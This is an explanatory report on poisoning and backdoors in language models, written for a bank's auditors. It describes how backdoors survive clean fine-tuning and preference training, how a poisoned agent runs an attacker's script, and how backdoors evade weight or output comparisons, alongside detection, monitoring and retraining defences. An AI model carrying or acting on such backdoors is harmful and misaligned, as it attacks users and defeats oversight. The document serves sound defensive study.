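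The researchers fine-tuned four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. They poisoned some of the harmful requests by adding a trigger sentence and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. When they poisoned 2% of the harmful requests, or 90 examples, the models gave harmful answers over 90% of the time with the trigger and close to 0% of the time without it.

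They then continued training with one of two common methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to favour the better answer in each pair. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method, used here with a separate reward model trained on the pairs to score answers. When the preference data were clean, both methods brought the success rate on a test of 250 harmful requests close to zero in all four models.

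The backdoor disappeared after clean DPO, but it worked on nearly every prompt when the researchers also poisoned the DPO preference data with the same trigger. However, poisoned DPO data can create this backdoor on their own. In Qwen3-1.7B, poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs gave a success rate of 92.8% with clean fine-tuning data. Poisoning 1% of the pairs and 0.5% of the fine-tuning refusals raised this to 100%. We can infer little from this small gain about whether the earlier backdoor had survived.

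The PPO results are better evidence. Poisoning 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect on a model fine-tuned on clean data, but it had a strong effect on the larger models if their fine-tuning data had also been poisoned. The earlier poisoning must therefore have contributed. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, resisted even the combined attack.

Auditors who tested either stage separately would have underestimated this risk, because an attacker who could poison both datasets would still succeed. One team might report no danger after poisoning a copy of the fine-tuning data and seeing the backdoor vanish after clean preference training. Another might report the same after poisoning the preference data and finding that this has little effect under PPO.

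### Suppression or removal

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor instead of eliminating it. The difference matters to the bank because a little further training could bring back behaviour that has only been suppressed. If training had removed the backdoor, the model would be no closer to the planted behaviour than one that never trained on the poison.

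The combined attacks don't quite establish suppression, because no clean training came between the two poisoned stages. The backdoor from fine-tuning was still active when the poisoned preference training began, so the second stage may have kept it active rather than revived it.

Another of their experiments tests persistence more directly. They poisoned the fine-tuning data, then ran clean DPO, then poisoned PPO. This time the backdoor mostly did not return in either Llama 8B or Qwen3-8B. The clean DPO had apparently removed most of it, or at least left nothing that this attack could revive. When they planted the backdoor in the DPO data instead, it lasted through the poisoned PPO stage.

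Another experiment used different triggers in fine-tuning and in the later DPO or PPO stage, as two attackers who didn't know about each other might. After poisoned DPO, the fine-tuning trigger had a small effect on Llama's answers, while the later trigger had a large one. After poisoned PPO, the fine-tuning trigger had no measurable effect. Poison in a later stage therefore seems to preserve an earlier backdoor mainly when the two share a trigger.

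An auditor who has the planted examples can test for suppression much as she would for canaries, by briefly retraining a copy of the cleaned model on a few of them. She does the same to a comparison model that had the same clean training but was never trained on the planted examples, then tests both on new prompts containing the trigger. If the cleaned model learns the behaviour from fewer examples, it had retained some trace of it. The comparison model needs the same clean training because harmless data can make a backdoor harder to learn, as Souly and colleagues found, so a freshly pretrained model might learn it faster than either.

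### An agent poisoned in pretraining

The strongest recent evidence that a backdoor can survive clean training comes from poisoned pretraining data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands, first through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, and finally reinforcement learning on command-line tasks whose results a program could check.

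The planted behaviour, or payload, was a command that downloads a script from an attacker's server and runs it. The researchers tested two triggers. One was a string of rare symbols, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in a user's own request.

These are the results for the rare string in the 4-billion-weight model, from a single training run at each level of poisoning. They give the share of about 1,000 triggered prompts on which the agent produced the payload at least once in 32 tries, followed by the share of all individual tries that produced it:

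| Poisoned share of the data | Measure | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | At least once in 32 tries | 22.5% | 24.2% | 20.0% |
| 0.1% | Single try | 4.73% | 4.79% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% (50,000 documents) | At least once in 32 tries | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.01% (50,000 documents) | Single try | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% (2,500 documents) | At least once in 32 tries | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
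| 0.0005% (2,500 documents) | Single try | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.07% |

At 0.1%, neither DPO nor reinforcement learning removed the backdoor. With 50,000 poisoned documents it almost disappeared, but the agent still occasionally produced the payload when the trigger was present, and never did on the same tasks without it. The final rate was slightly higher with 2,500 documents than with 50,000, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. In pretraining experiments by Souly's team, 250 documents were enough to install a gibberish backdoor, but none of the agents Hu and colleagues tested with that number produced the payload after post-training.

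The 0.1% run in the table was also the strongest of three. On average across the three runs, the agent produced the payload at least once in 32 tries on 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% of prompts after the successive stages. The final rate ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

The file-path trigger was far more effective. At 0.1% poison, the three-run averages were 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7%, and paths that didn't occur in the poisoned documents worked as well as those that did. The poisoned documents behind all these figures stated in ordinary prose what should happen when the trigger appears. When the poisoned documents were example conversations instead, the final average for the file-path trigger was only 3.2%.

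The run with the final rate of 20.0% had produced the payload on 0.2% of prompts before supervised fine-tuning. The pretrained model hadn't yet learned the format in which users give an agent its tasks. Clean fine-tuning taught it that format, and the backdoor appeared. If the bank buys a pretrained model and tests it for backdoors before fine-tuning, it could find almost nothing and still end up with a compromised agent.

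### One try or 32

The first row of the table reports pass-at-32, the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears at least once in 32 tries. This measure can make a backdoor look much stronger than the single-try rate does. If the agent were equally likely to produce the payload on every triggered prompt, the formula for repeated attempts to extract a secret would turn a single-try rate of 3.96% into 1 − (1 − 0.0396)³², or 73%. The observed figure was 20.0%, so the successes were concentrated on certain prompts. The payload never appeared on about four-fifths of the prompts, and it appeared in an average of about 20% of tries, or six of the 32, on the rest.

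The single-try rate estimates the danger to a user whose request contains the trigger once. Pass-at-32 is more relevant if an attacker can make the agent read the trigger repeatedly and needs only one success, which is why Hu and colleagues prefer it. An auditor should report both, and should never compare one study's pass-at-32 with another study's single-try rate. For example, the final pass-at-32 of 20.0% in this run is five times the 4% that Cui and colleagues measured in their LLaMA model after clean fine-tuning. If Cui's team counted one answer per prompt, as they appear to have done, their 4% should instead be compared with this run's single-try rate, which is almost the same.

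### Why the results differ

The experiments since *Sleeper Agents* differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Where the backdoor came from | Later clean training | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia | Pretraining | More pretraining text | Share of triggered prompts | Slow fall from nearly 100% |
| Souly and colleagues, Llama | Start of fine-tuning | 100,000 harmless instructions | Share of triggered prompts | Near 0% |
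| Cui and colleagues, two larger models | Fine-tuning | The same task | Share of triggered prompts | 87% to 4%, and 46% to 0% |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Fine-tuning | DPO or PPO | Share of triggered prompts | Near 0% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion weights, rare string | Pretraining | Fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning | At least once in 32 tries | 10.5% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion weights, file path | Pretraining | Fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning | At least once in 32 tries | 92.7% |

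The content of the later training data seems to matter more than the amount. As with memorised text, clean examples weaken a backdoor most when they push the weights in the opposite direction to the planted behaviour, and they can strengthen it when they push in the same direction.

Another experiment fits this account. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5-Turbo models that switched to German after a trigger and fine-tuned them to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples cut the trigger's success rate to below 30%, though not to zero. In Pythia, 2,000 examples cut it almost to zero. The examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, because they trained the models to avoid German even where it would normally be appropriate. Removing Llama's backdoor with harmless instructions took far more examples, although the models and behaviours differ too much for an exact comparison.

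The preference data used by Sanderson and colleagues also worked against the planted behaviour, because it trained the models to prefer harmless answers to the kind of request that the trigger unlocked. The post-training data for the command-line agents instead mixed general instructions, command-line tasks and safety examples. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to follow instructions and use tools from such data without unlearning a false rule about one kind of file path. Earlier research on poisoned pretraining data, which Souly and colleagues cite, similarly found that backdoors producing gibberish survived supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but those unlocking harmful answers mostly did not. Safety training directly discourages harmful answers but does little to change how a model responds to a meaningless string.

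Fine-tuning on clean data from the same task doesn't always weaken a backdoor, though. Cui and colleagues compared two backdoors whose gradients agreed to different degrees with those of the clean task. After clean fine-tuning, the one with less agreement fell from 100% to 70%, and the other stayed at 100%. The comparison is small, but it means the bank can't assume that a method that removed a plain backdoor in a test would remove one an attacker designed to last.

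The evidence on model size mostly agrees with *Sleeper Agents*. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the final pass-at-32 rate for the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the next and 92.7% in the largest. Sanderson and colleagues could combine fine-tuning and PPO poison successfully only in models with more than 1.7 billion weights. But with 50,000 poisoned documents, Hu and colleagues got a higher final rate for the rare string in the model with 1.7 billion weights (20.8%) than in the model with 4 billion (0.8%). The smaller model had trained on 40 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, so the poison made up a larger share of its data. Each figure comes from one run, so chance could also explain some of the gap. None of these models has more than 8 billion weights, except perhaps GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose size OpenAI has not published.

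Existing experiments do not establish whether backdoors from pretraining are harder to remove than those from fine-tuning, because they differed in more than the training stage. The agents with 0.1% poison had trained on about 500,000 poisoned documents, while the models in the preference experiments had trained on at most a few hundred poisoned examples and learned different behaviours. No study has yet planted the same behaviour at each stage, with a comparable dose, and followed it through the same clean training. Souly and colleagues think the fine-tuning method could also matter. They suspect that OpenAI's service used something like LoRA, which would have confined GPT-3.5-Turbo's backdoor to relatively few weights and may have made it easier to remove.

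### What no successes can show

Suppose the bank's auditor knows the trigger phrase and tests it on 300 new messages. The phrase makes the model reveal account details on 270 of them before clean fine-tuning and on none afterwards. The true success rate after fine-tuning could still be above zero, because a rare behaviour may not appear in 300 attempts.

If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 independent prompts is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

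$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

The auditor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the trigger works on no more than about 1% of such messages. This bound is roughly three divided by the number of prompts, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts. The clean fine-tuning has clearly had a large effect, but at a rate of 1%, an attacker who sent the phrase 500 times would still succeed about five times.

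The calculation assumes that the 300 prompts are independent and represent the messages the bank expects. If the auditor writes 10 messages and rewords each 30 times, the bound is too optimistic, because the backdoor may work on some subjects and not others. Generating 32 answers to each prompt still gives only 300 independent prompts, not 9,600.

A test of this size could easily miss a rare backdoor. The agent with 50,000 poisoned documents, for example, had a final single-try rate of 0.04%. If the auditor sent it 300 triggered prompts once each, she would have an 89% chance of seeing nothing. Trying each prompt 32 times would reduce that chance to about 9%, and trying 9,600 different prompts once each would reduce it to about 2%. Both generate 9,600 answers, so if the number of answers is the main limit, new prompts are more useful than repeated tries.

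The bound also covers only the trigger and behaviour that the auditor tested. If the poisoned records used a different phrase, she could see no successes in 300 prompts even if the real trigger worked every time. The same could happen if the records taught a behaviour she didn't check for, such as running a command instead of disclosing account details. The bound also applies only to the model as it was when she tested it. One of the agents that Hu and colleagues trained went from 0.2% to 22.5% after fine-tuning on clean data, so the bank would have to repeat the test after every new round of training.

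## Reducing retention and checking a finished model

The bank has the most control over memorised numbers and backdoors before training, when it can still delete a record. During training, it can limit how much of each record the model retains, though this usually lowers accuracy somewhat. After training, unless the bank starts again from the pretrained weights, it can only search for what the model has learned or try to overwrite it.

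### Cleaning and recording the data

Removing duplicates takes little work and should help, because models memorise repeated text more readily. Downey and colleagues, citing earlier research, call deduplication surprisingly effective, but they point out that models can also memorise text that appears very few times.

A search for identical records would miss a complaint that a customer sent twice with different greetings, so the developer should look for near-copies too. She should also search for repeated reference numbers, which may occur in records that have little else in common. Deduplication does little against an attacker whose poisoned records all differ.

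Many companies also run software that replaces names, dates and numbers with placeholders. Downey and colleagues tested such a scrubber on their 50 planted sentences. At the higher doses, a model trained on scrubbed text completed two fewer sentences than one trained on the original text. The scrubber had replaced the sensitive endings of those two with a date placeholder, but left the other 48 endings unchanged, including one about a lost pregnancy. The researchers had written the sentences to get past a scrubber, so this failure rate isn't typical. A scrubber should do much better on the bank's reference numbers, which have a fixed format.

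Poisoned records are harder to screen for. The examples in *Homeopathic Learning* that taught a model to answer in German were lists of integers. Tänzer and colleagues clustered training losses to find wrong labels. That method and Zhao and colleagues' ForgetFilter both look for records that conflict with the rest of the data, but a well-made poisoned record may not conflict with it.

The bank should therefore log each record's supplier, arrival date and position in training. If one record turns out to be bad, the bank can then find the others from the same source and retrain without them. The log does not prevent problems by itself, and it is less useful if the supplier had already mixed data from several sources.

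### Stopping earlier and penalising memorised sequences

Training for fewer epochs reduces memorisation, but the checkpoint with the best validation loss may come too late to prevent it. Slack and Al Moubayed instead stopped training when their early-warning score for partial matches averaged more than 20% across the training set.

They also built the idea into the loss. Their penalty applies when the fine-tuned model becomes much more confident about a short sequence than the pretrained model is. For comparison they tested an existing method, Goldfish loss, which leaves randomly chosen tokens out of the loss. These are averages over six models with 2.8 to 70 billion weights:

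| Method | Training texts completed word for word | Task performance lost |
|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 18.44% | – |
| Early stopping | 8.29% | 7.80% |
| Goldfish loss | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| Penalty on sequences | 5.45% | 4.95% |

The penalty cut memorisation by about 70% compared with no countermeasure. The advertised reduction of up to 40% is relative to early stopping. The penalty worked better than Goldfish loss on every model except Mistral 7B, but the developer has to run the pretrained model alongside the one she is training. Early stopping is the simplest method but reduced performance the most, and even a 5% loss might be too much for the bank.

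Averaging over the whole training set could also hide memorisation of the records that matter. If the model learned to complete 64 of 10,000 records perfectly and its scores on the rest stayed the same, the average score would rise by at most 0.64 percentage points. The developer should compute separate averages for canaries and for records that contain private details.

Some developers rely on L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. Downey and colleagues found that it reduced memorisation noticeably, but only at strengths above the one that gave the best validation loss. A developer who chose the strength by validation loss, as is usual, would have set it too low to reduce memorisation noticeably.

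### Leaving sensitive tokens out of the loss

A developer who knows which tokens contain private details can exclude only those tokens from the loss. Training on Lane Keaton's record would then not reward the model for predicting 5224, but the model would still learn to name the topic.

Dropping tokens from the loss at random protects short secrets less well. If training drops each token with a probability of one in four, about 32% of four-digit codes with one token per digit will keep every digit in the loss. If a code loses one digit and the model memorises the other three, an attacker has only 10 codes to try.

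A developer who masks a number has to mask every copy of it in the response. The model also gets no training in what to write at the masked position, so it may make up a number. It is safer to replace the number with a placeholder in both the message and the response. If a reply needs the real number, ordinary software can insert it after the model has written the placeholder.

### Training fewer weights

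Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models*, compared full fine-tuning with methods that train only part of the model. They also tested three prompt-based methods, which freeze every weight and train a few vectors that guide the model's processing of the input. They measured memorisation by AUC, which is the chance that a membership test gives a random training example a more suspicious score than a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are results for a test based on loss, after five epochs on Wikipedia text:

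| Model | Full fine-tuning | Output layer only | LoRA | Prompt-based methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.49–0.50 |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 (1 billion) | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.48–0.50 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48–0.49 |

LoRA left no detectable trace in the smaller models but a clear one in the largest. Ilić and colleagues also found that LoRA's advantage shrank as models got larger.

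The settings may have made LoRA look better at limiting memorisation than it is. Hou and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method, although Thinking Machines found that LoRA needs a much higher one. They also applied LoRA only to the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly the model attends to each earlier token. The value and output matrices, which determine what information it takes from those tokens, seem to memorise more. In *AI Safety*, a supervised research report, Savine (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 3,000 short medical texts. With rank-1 LoRA, the AUC was 0.80 for the value matrices and 0.68 for the query or key matrices.

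Lowering the rank gave little protection in Savine's experiments. Going from rank 4 to rank 1 reduced the AUC for the value matrices only from 0.83 to 0.80. With LoRA on all four kinds of matrix, memorisation stopped rising at about rank 50. The bank could avoid applying LoRA to the value and output matrices, but in the original LoRA paper's tests these were also the most useful for one of two tasks.

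The prompt-based methods look safest, though their AUC was not always at chance. When Llama 2 7B learned to turn structured facts into sentences, it was between 0.58 and 0.63, compared with 0.85 for LoRA. P-tuning, one of the three methods, had a better validation perplexity than LoRA on Wikipedia text (7.6 against 8.3) but a worse one on the structured facts (1.64 against 1.52). Hou and colleagues suggest that these methods mostly redirect abilities the model already has. If so, they may work poorly for a task new to the model. The bank would need to test their accuracy on its own messages, because the researchers measured only perplexity.

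### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these methods with a mathematical guarantee. Let *A* be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible trained models,

$$P[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A small *ε* means adding or removing one record hardly changes which model is likely to result. The second number, *δ*, allows a small chance of a larger leak, and developers usually set it far below one divided by the number of records.

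With an *ε* of 1 and a negligible *δ*, a membership test that wrongly flags 1% of unseen records can correctly flag at most 2.7% of training records. With an *ε* of 5, the limit would be 148%, so it would not constrain the test at that false-positive rate.

The usual method, DP-SGD, changes each update as follows:

1. It computes the gradient for each example separately, which gives the change to the weights that this example favours.
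2. It scales down any gradient longer than a fixed limit, so that no example can have an unusually large effect.
3. It adds the gradients together with random noise in proportion to the limit, then updates the weights.

Downey and colleagues report that differential privacy reliably prevented memorisation in their experiments, while most of the informal methods largely failed. They fine-tuned a model with only 82 million weights, and the protection reduced performance somewhat and required more computation. The loss of accuracy depends on *ε* and on the amount of data, so the bank would have to measure it on its own task. Accuracy on rare complaints would probably fall first, because the noise can more easily obscure a pattern that occurs in only a few records.

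The guarantee also weakens for information that appears more than once. If Lane Keaton's number is in three records, applying the inequality three times replaces *ε* with 3*ε*. If *ε* is 1, the limit on the test rises from 2.7% to about 20%. The bank should therefore treat all of a customer's records as one unit.

### Clean fine-tuning

If the model is already trained, the bank can fine-tune it again on clean data, preferably examples that directly counter the suspected behaviour. Some backdoors survive this, as the earlier experiments showed, and the model may memorise any private details in the new data.

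### Searching the weights for a trigger

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can try many possible triggers. To test such searches, Hughes, Xing and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models from six base models with 1 to 70 billion weights (*ToxScreen*, 2026). In these tests, the auditor has the model's weights and knows which behaviour she fears, but has neither the training data nor a clean version of the model.

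In the simplest search, the researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put the trigger in the list and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. An auditor might have neither advantage, especially if the trigger is a phrase. The search also requires generating about 3.6 million responses per model.

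A high rank can be meaningless. In one Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked first for making the model label harmful messages as safe, but 97% of the random tokens also had this effect. In another model, trained to stop refusing when the trigger was present, the trigger ranked only 345th. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of the false candidates by also measuring how each candidate changes the link between the input and the weights involved in the behaviour, but they don't give an overall false-alarm rate. Three more sophisticated searches used gradients to construct a trigger, but none recovered the planted one.

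If the original model is available, the auditor can examine what fine-tuning changed, which researchers call model diffing. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several model diffing methods on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The best method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, finds the main directions of change in each layer, and translates each direction into a ranked list of words. For a model that brought up whales after a trigger, "whale" ranked first. A word for the planted behaviour was among the top 10 words in 11 of 12 tests.

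The auditor doesn't need the training data or the trigger, but she has to recognise which word in the list is revealing. The researchers scored the lists against words they had chosen in advance, so 11 out of 12 doesn't measure how often an auditor would succeed. They also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. For one backdoor that unlocked harmful answers, trained with LoRA, words about refusal ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. Those words showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, which can also happen in a harmless model.

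An auditor should compare both the outputs and the weights of the two models, because an attacker can hide from either comparison alone. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the whale model to give whale words a very low probability when the trigger was absent. The output comparison, which uses ordinary text, had ranked "whale" first, but after this training it ranked every whale word below 8,000th. The weight comparison still ranked a whale word first. When the researchers instead rearranged the original whale model's internal units without changing what it computed, the highest-ranked whale word fell to 101st in the weight comparison but stayed first in the output comparison.

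These results may not apply to the bank if only a few of its records are bad. Every model that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested was trained on data that was at least 20% poisoned, whereas 50 bad records in 10,000 would be 0.5%. Most of the models in the search by Hughes and colleagues were trained on data that was 10% poisoned, and none on data that was less than 1% poisoned.

### Watching what the model does

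Pallakonda and colleagues tested detectors for their credential-upload backdoor in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The most practical one inspects each tool call before it runs, so it doesn't need the model's weights or training data. A small classifier screens the calls and passes the most suspicious ones to a language model, which reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the call.

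On 10,007 calls from the conversations used in training, this monitor caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. The classifier alone also caught every malicious call but wrongly flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones. The full monitor added an average of about half a second per call. All the malicious calls contained the same upload command, so the perfect detection rate may not hold for other commands.

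The researchers also sampled responses at high temperature, which makes improbable outputs more common. At a temperature of 2.0, the six poisoned models tried to upload credentials on 2.1% to 4.1% of requests without the trigger. A model trained only on clean conversations never did so in 12,000 attempts. The researchers knew which command to look for, but an auditor who didn't would need the classifier to recognise it. They haven't tested high-temperature sampling with the classifier on other commands.

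An auditor can also measure how far fine-tuning moved the weights. The largest shift in the poisoned 4-billion-weight model was 2.2 times the largest shift in its clean counterpart. For the 8-billion-weight model, it was about 1.5 times. The auditor needs the original model, the training recipe and enough clean data to train the counterpart.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Detection | False alarms |
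|---|---|---|---|
| Token search, Hughes and colleagues | Weights and the feared behaviour | True trigger first in 14 of 28 cases | No overall rate |
| Weight comparison, Petrowitsch and colleagues | Weights and the original model | Telling word in the first 10 in 11 of 12 tests | No rate, but one control looked the same as its backdoored model |
| Tool-call monitor, Pallakonda and colleagues | Tool calls and the conversation | 100%, for one command | 1.73% of legitimate calls |
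| High-temperature sampling, Pallakonda and colleagues | Weights and a way to recognise the command | Command appeared in all six poisoned models | None in 12,000 attempts |
| Size of weight changes, Pallakonda and colleagues | Original model, recipe and clean data | Larger in both poisoned models | No rate |

Ordinary benchmarks are an unreliable way to detect planted behaviours. Hughes and colleagues found that some backdoors changed a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, by up to 10 percentage points compared with a clean model, and they suggest treating such a change as a warning sign. But Pallakonda and colleagues found a difference of less than 0.3 points between their poisoned and clean 8-billion-weight models, so the warning may only work for certain planted behaviours.

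### Remedies for memorisation may not stop a backdoor

A model can learn a backdoor without being able to reproduce the poisoned examples, so reducing word-for-word memorisation does not necessarily make it harder to poison.

Several of the remedies above would miss a backdoor. Tan and colleagues used the single word "Sure" as the poisoned response, so a penalty on sequences of four to six tokens wouldn't apply to the response. Masking customers' numbers doesn't change a poisoned response that contains no number. Differential privacy limits the effect of one record, but for 50 poisoned records the factor in the guarantee is *e* to the power 50*ε*, which is too large to be a practical limit at ordinary values of *ε*. The noise and the limit on gradients might still weaken a backdoor, but the guarantee doesn't cover this.

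LoRA doesn't reliably protect against backdoors either. Pallakonda and colleagues used it to install their credential-upload backdoor. In tests by Petrowitsch and colleagues, the backdoor that unlocked harmful answers worked on 73% of triggered requests after LoRA and 95% after full fine-tuning, but the two training setups also differed in other ways.

Some measures should help against both memorisation and backdoors. Deleting a bad record removes its text and its contribution to a backdoor. A lower learning rate usually reduces memorisation, and in Souly and colleagues' GPT-3.5-Turbo experiments it also raised the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor.

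The studies by Slack and Al Moubayed, Hou and colleagues and Savine measured memorisation without testing triggers, so they can't show how far reducing memorisation also weakens triggers. The bank could test this by planting canaries and a harmless triggered behaviour in the same training run, then repeating the run with the remedy. If the canaries' exposure falls but the attack success rate doesn't, the remedy has reduced only memorisation.

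### Fifty suspect records in 10,000

Suppose a team has fine-tuned a model on 10,000 outside records and then learns that 50 may be poisoned. Using its log, the team traces all 50 to one supplier, who provided 500 records in total. The team can't dismiss the risk just because the suspect records make up 0.5% of the data.

The team should first take the model out of service or cut off its access to tools and account data. It should keep the weights, the records and their order. Then it should retrain from the original pretrained weights without any of the supplier's 500 records, because the 50 are only the ones somebody noticed. For a run this short, retraining is probably less work than trying to prove that the old model is safe. Training the old weights further would not give the same assurance.

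To find out what the 50 suspect records did, the team also trains on all 10,000 records and on the 9,950 left after removing the 50. Together with the version without the 500, this makes three versions, each trained with three random seeds, for nine runs in total. The team then looks for a feature that the 50 share, such as a phrase or a header, and tests each model on 300 new messages with that feature, 300 with a similar one and 300 with neither. It also checks whether the models rank any private numbers from the 50 records above numbers that were never issued.

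The decision depends on which versions show the triggered behaviour:

| All 10,000 | Without the 50 | Without the 500 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | The 50 are probably necessary for the backdoor. Deploy the version without the 500, and check what the old model did while in service. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The supplier's other records are involved too. Deploy the version without the 500. |
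| Yes | Yes | Yes | The cause is elsewhere, perhaps in another supplier's data or the pretrained model. Deploy none of them. |
| No | No | No | The tests found no backdoor, but the team may have guessed the wrong trigger. Deploy the version without the 500. |

In this table, "no" means no successes in 300 triggered prompts for any of the three seeds, so each model's true success rate could still be about 1%. The team also has to check accuracy on held-out messages before deployment. If the supplier provided most of the examples of some topic, the new model may handle that topic badly, and the team will need replacement records from somebody else.

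If the team can't retrain, perhaps because it bought the model already fine-tuned, it has weaker options. It can fine-tune on normal replies to the kinds of message in the suspect records, compare the weights with the original model if that is public, and monitor tool calls. At the false-alarm rate that Pallakonda and colleagues measured, monitoring would flag about 173 of every 10,000 legitimate calls for review. With so small a share of poison, a clean weight comparison would be little evidence that the model is safe. The team should therefore also remove any access that the model doesn't need for its job. A model that sorts messages by topic doesn't need account records or the ability to run commands.
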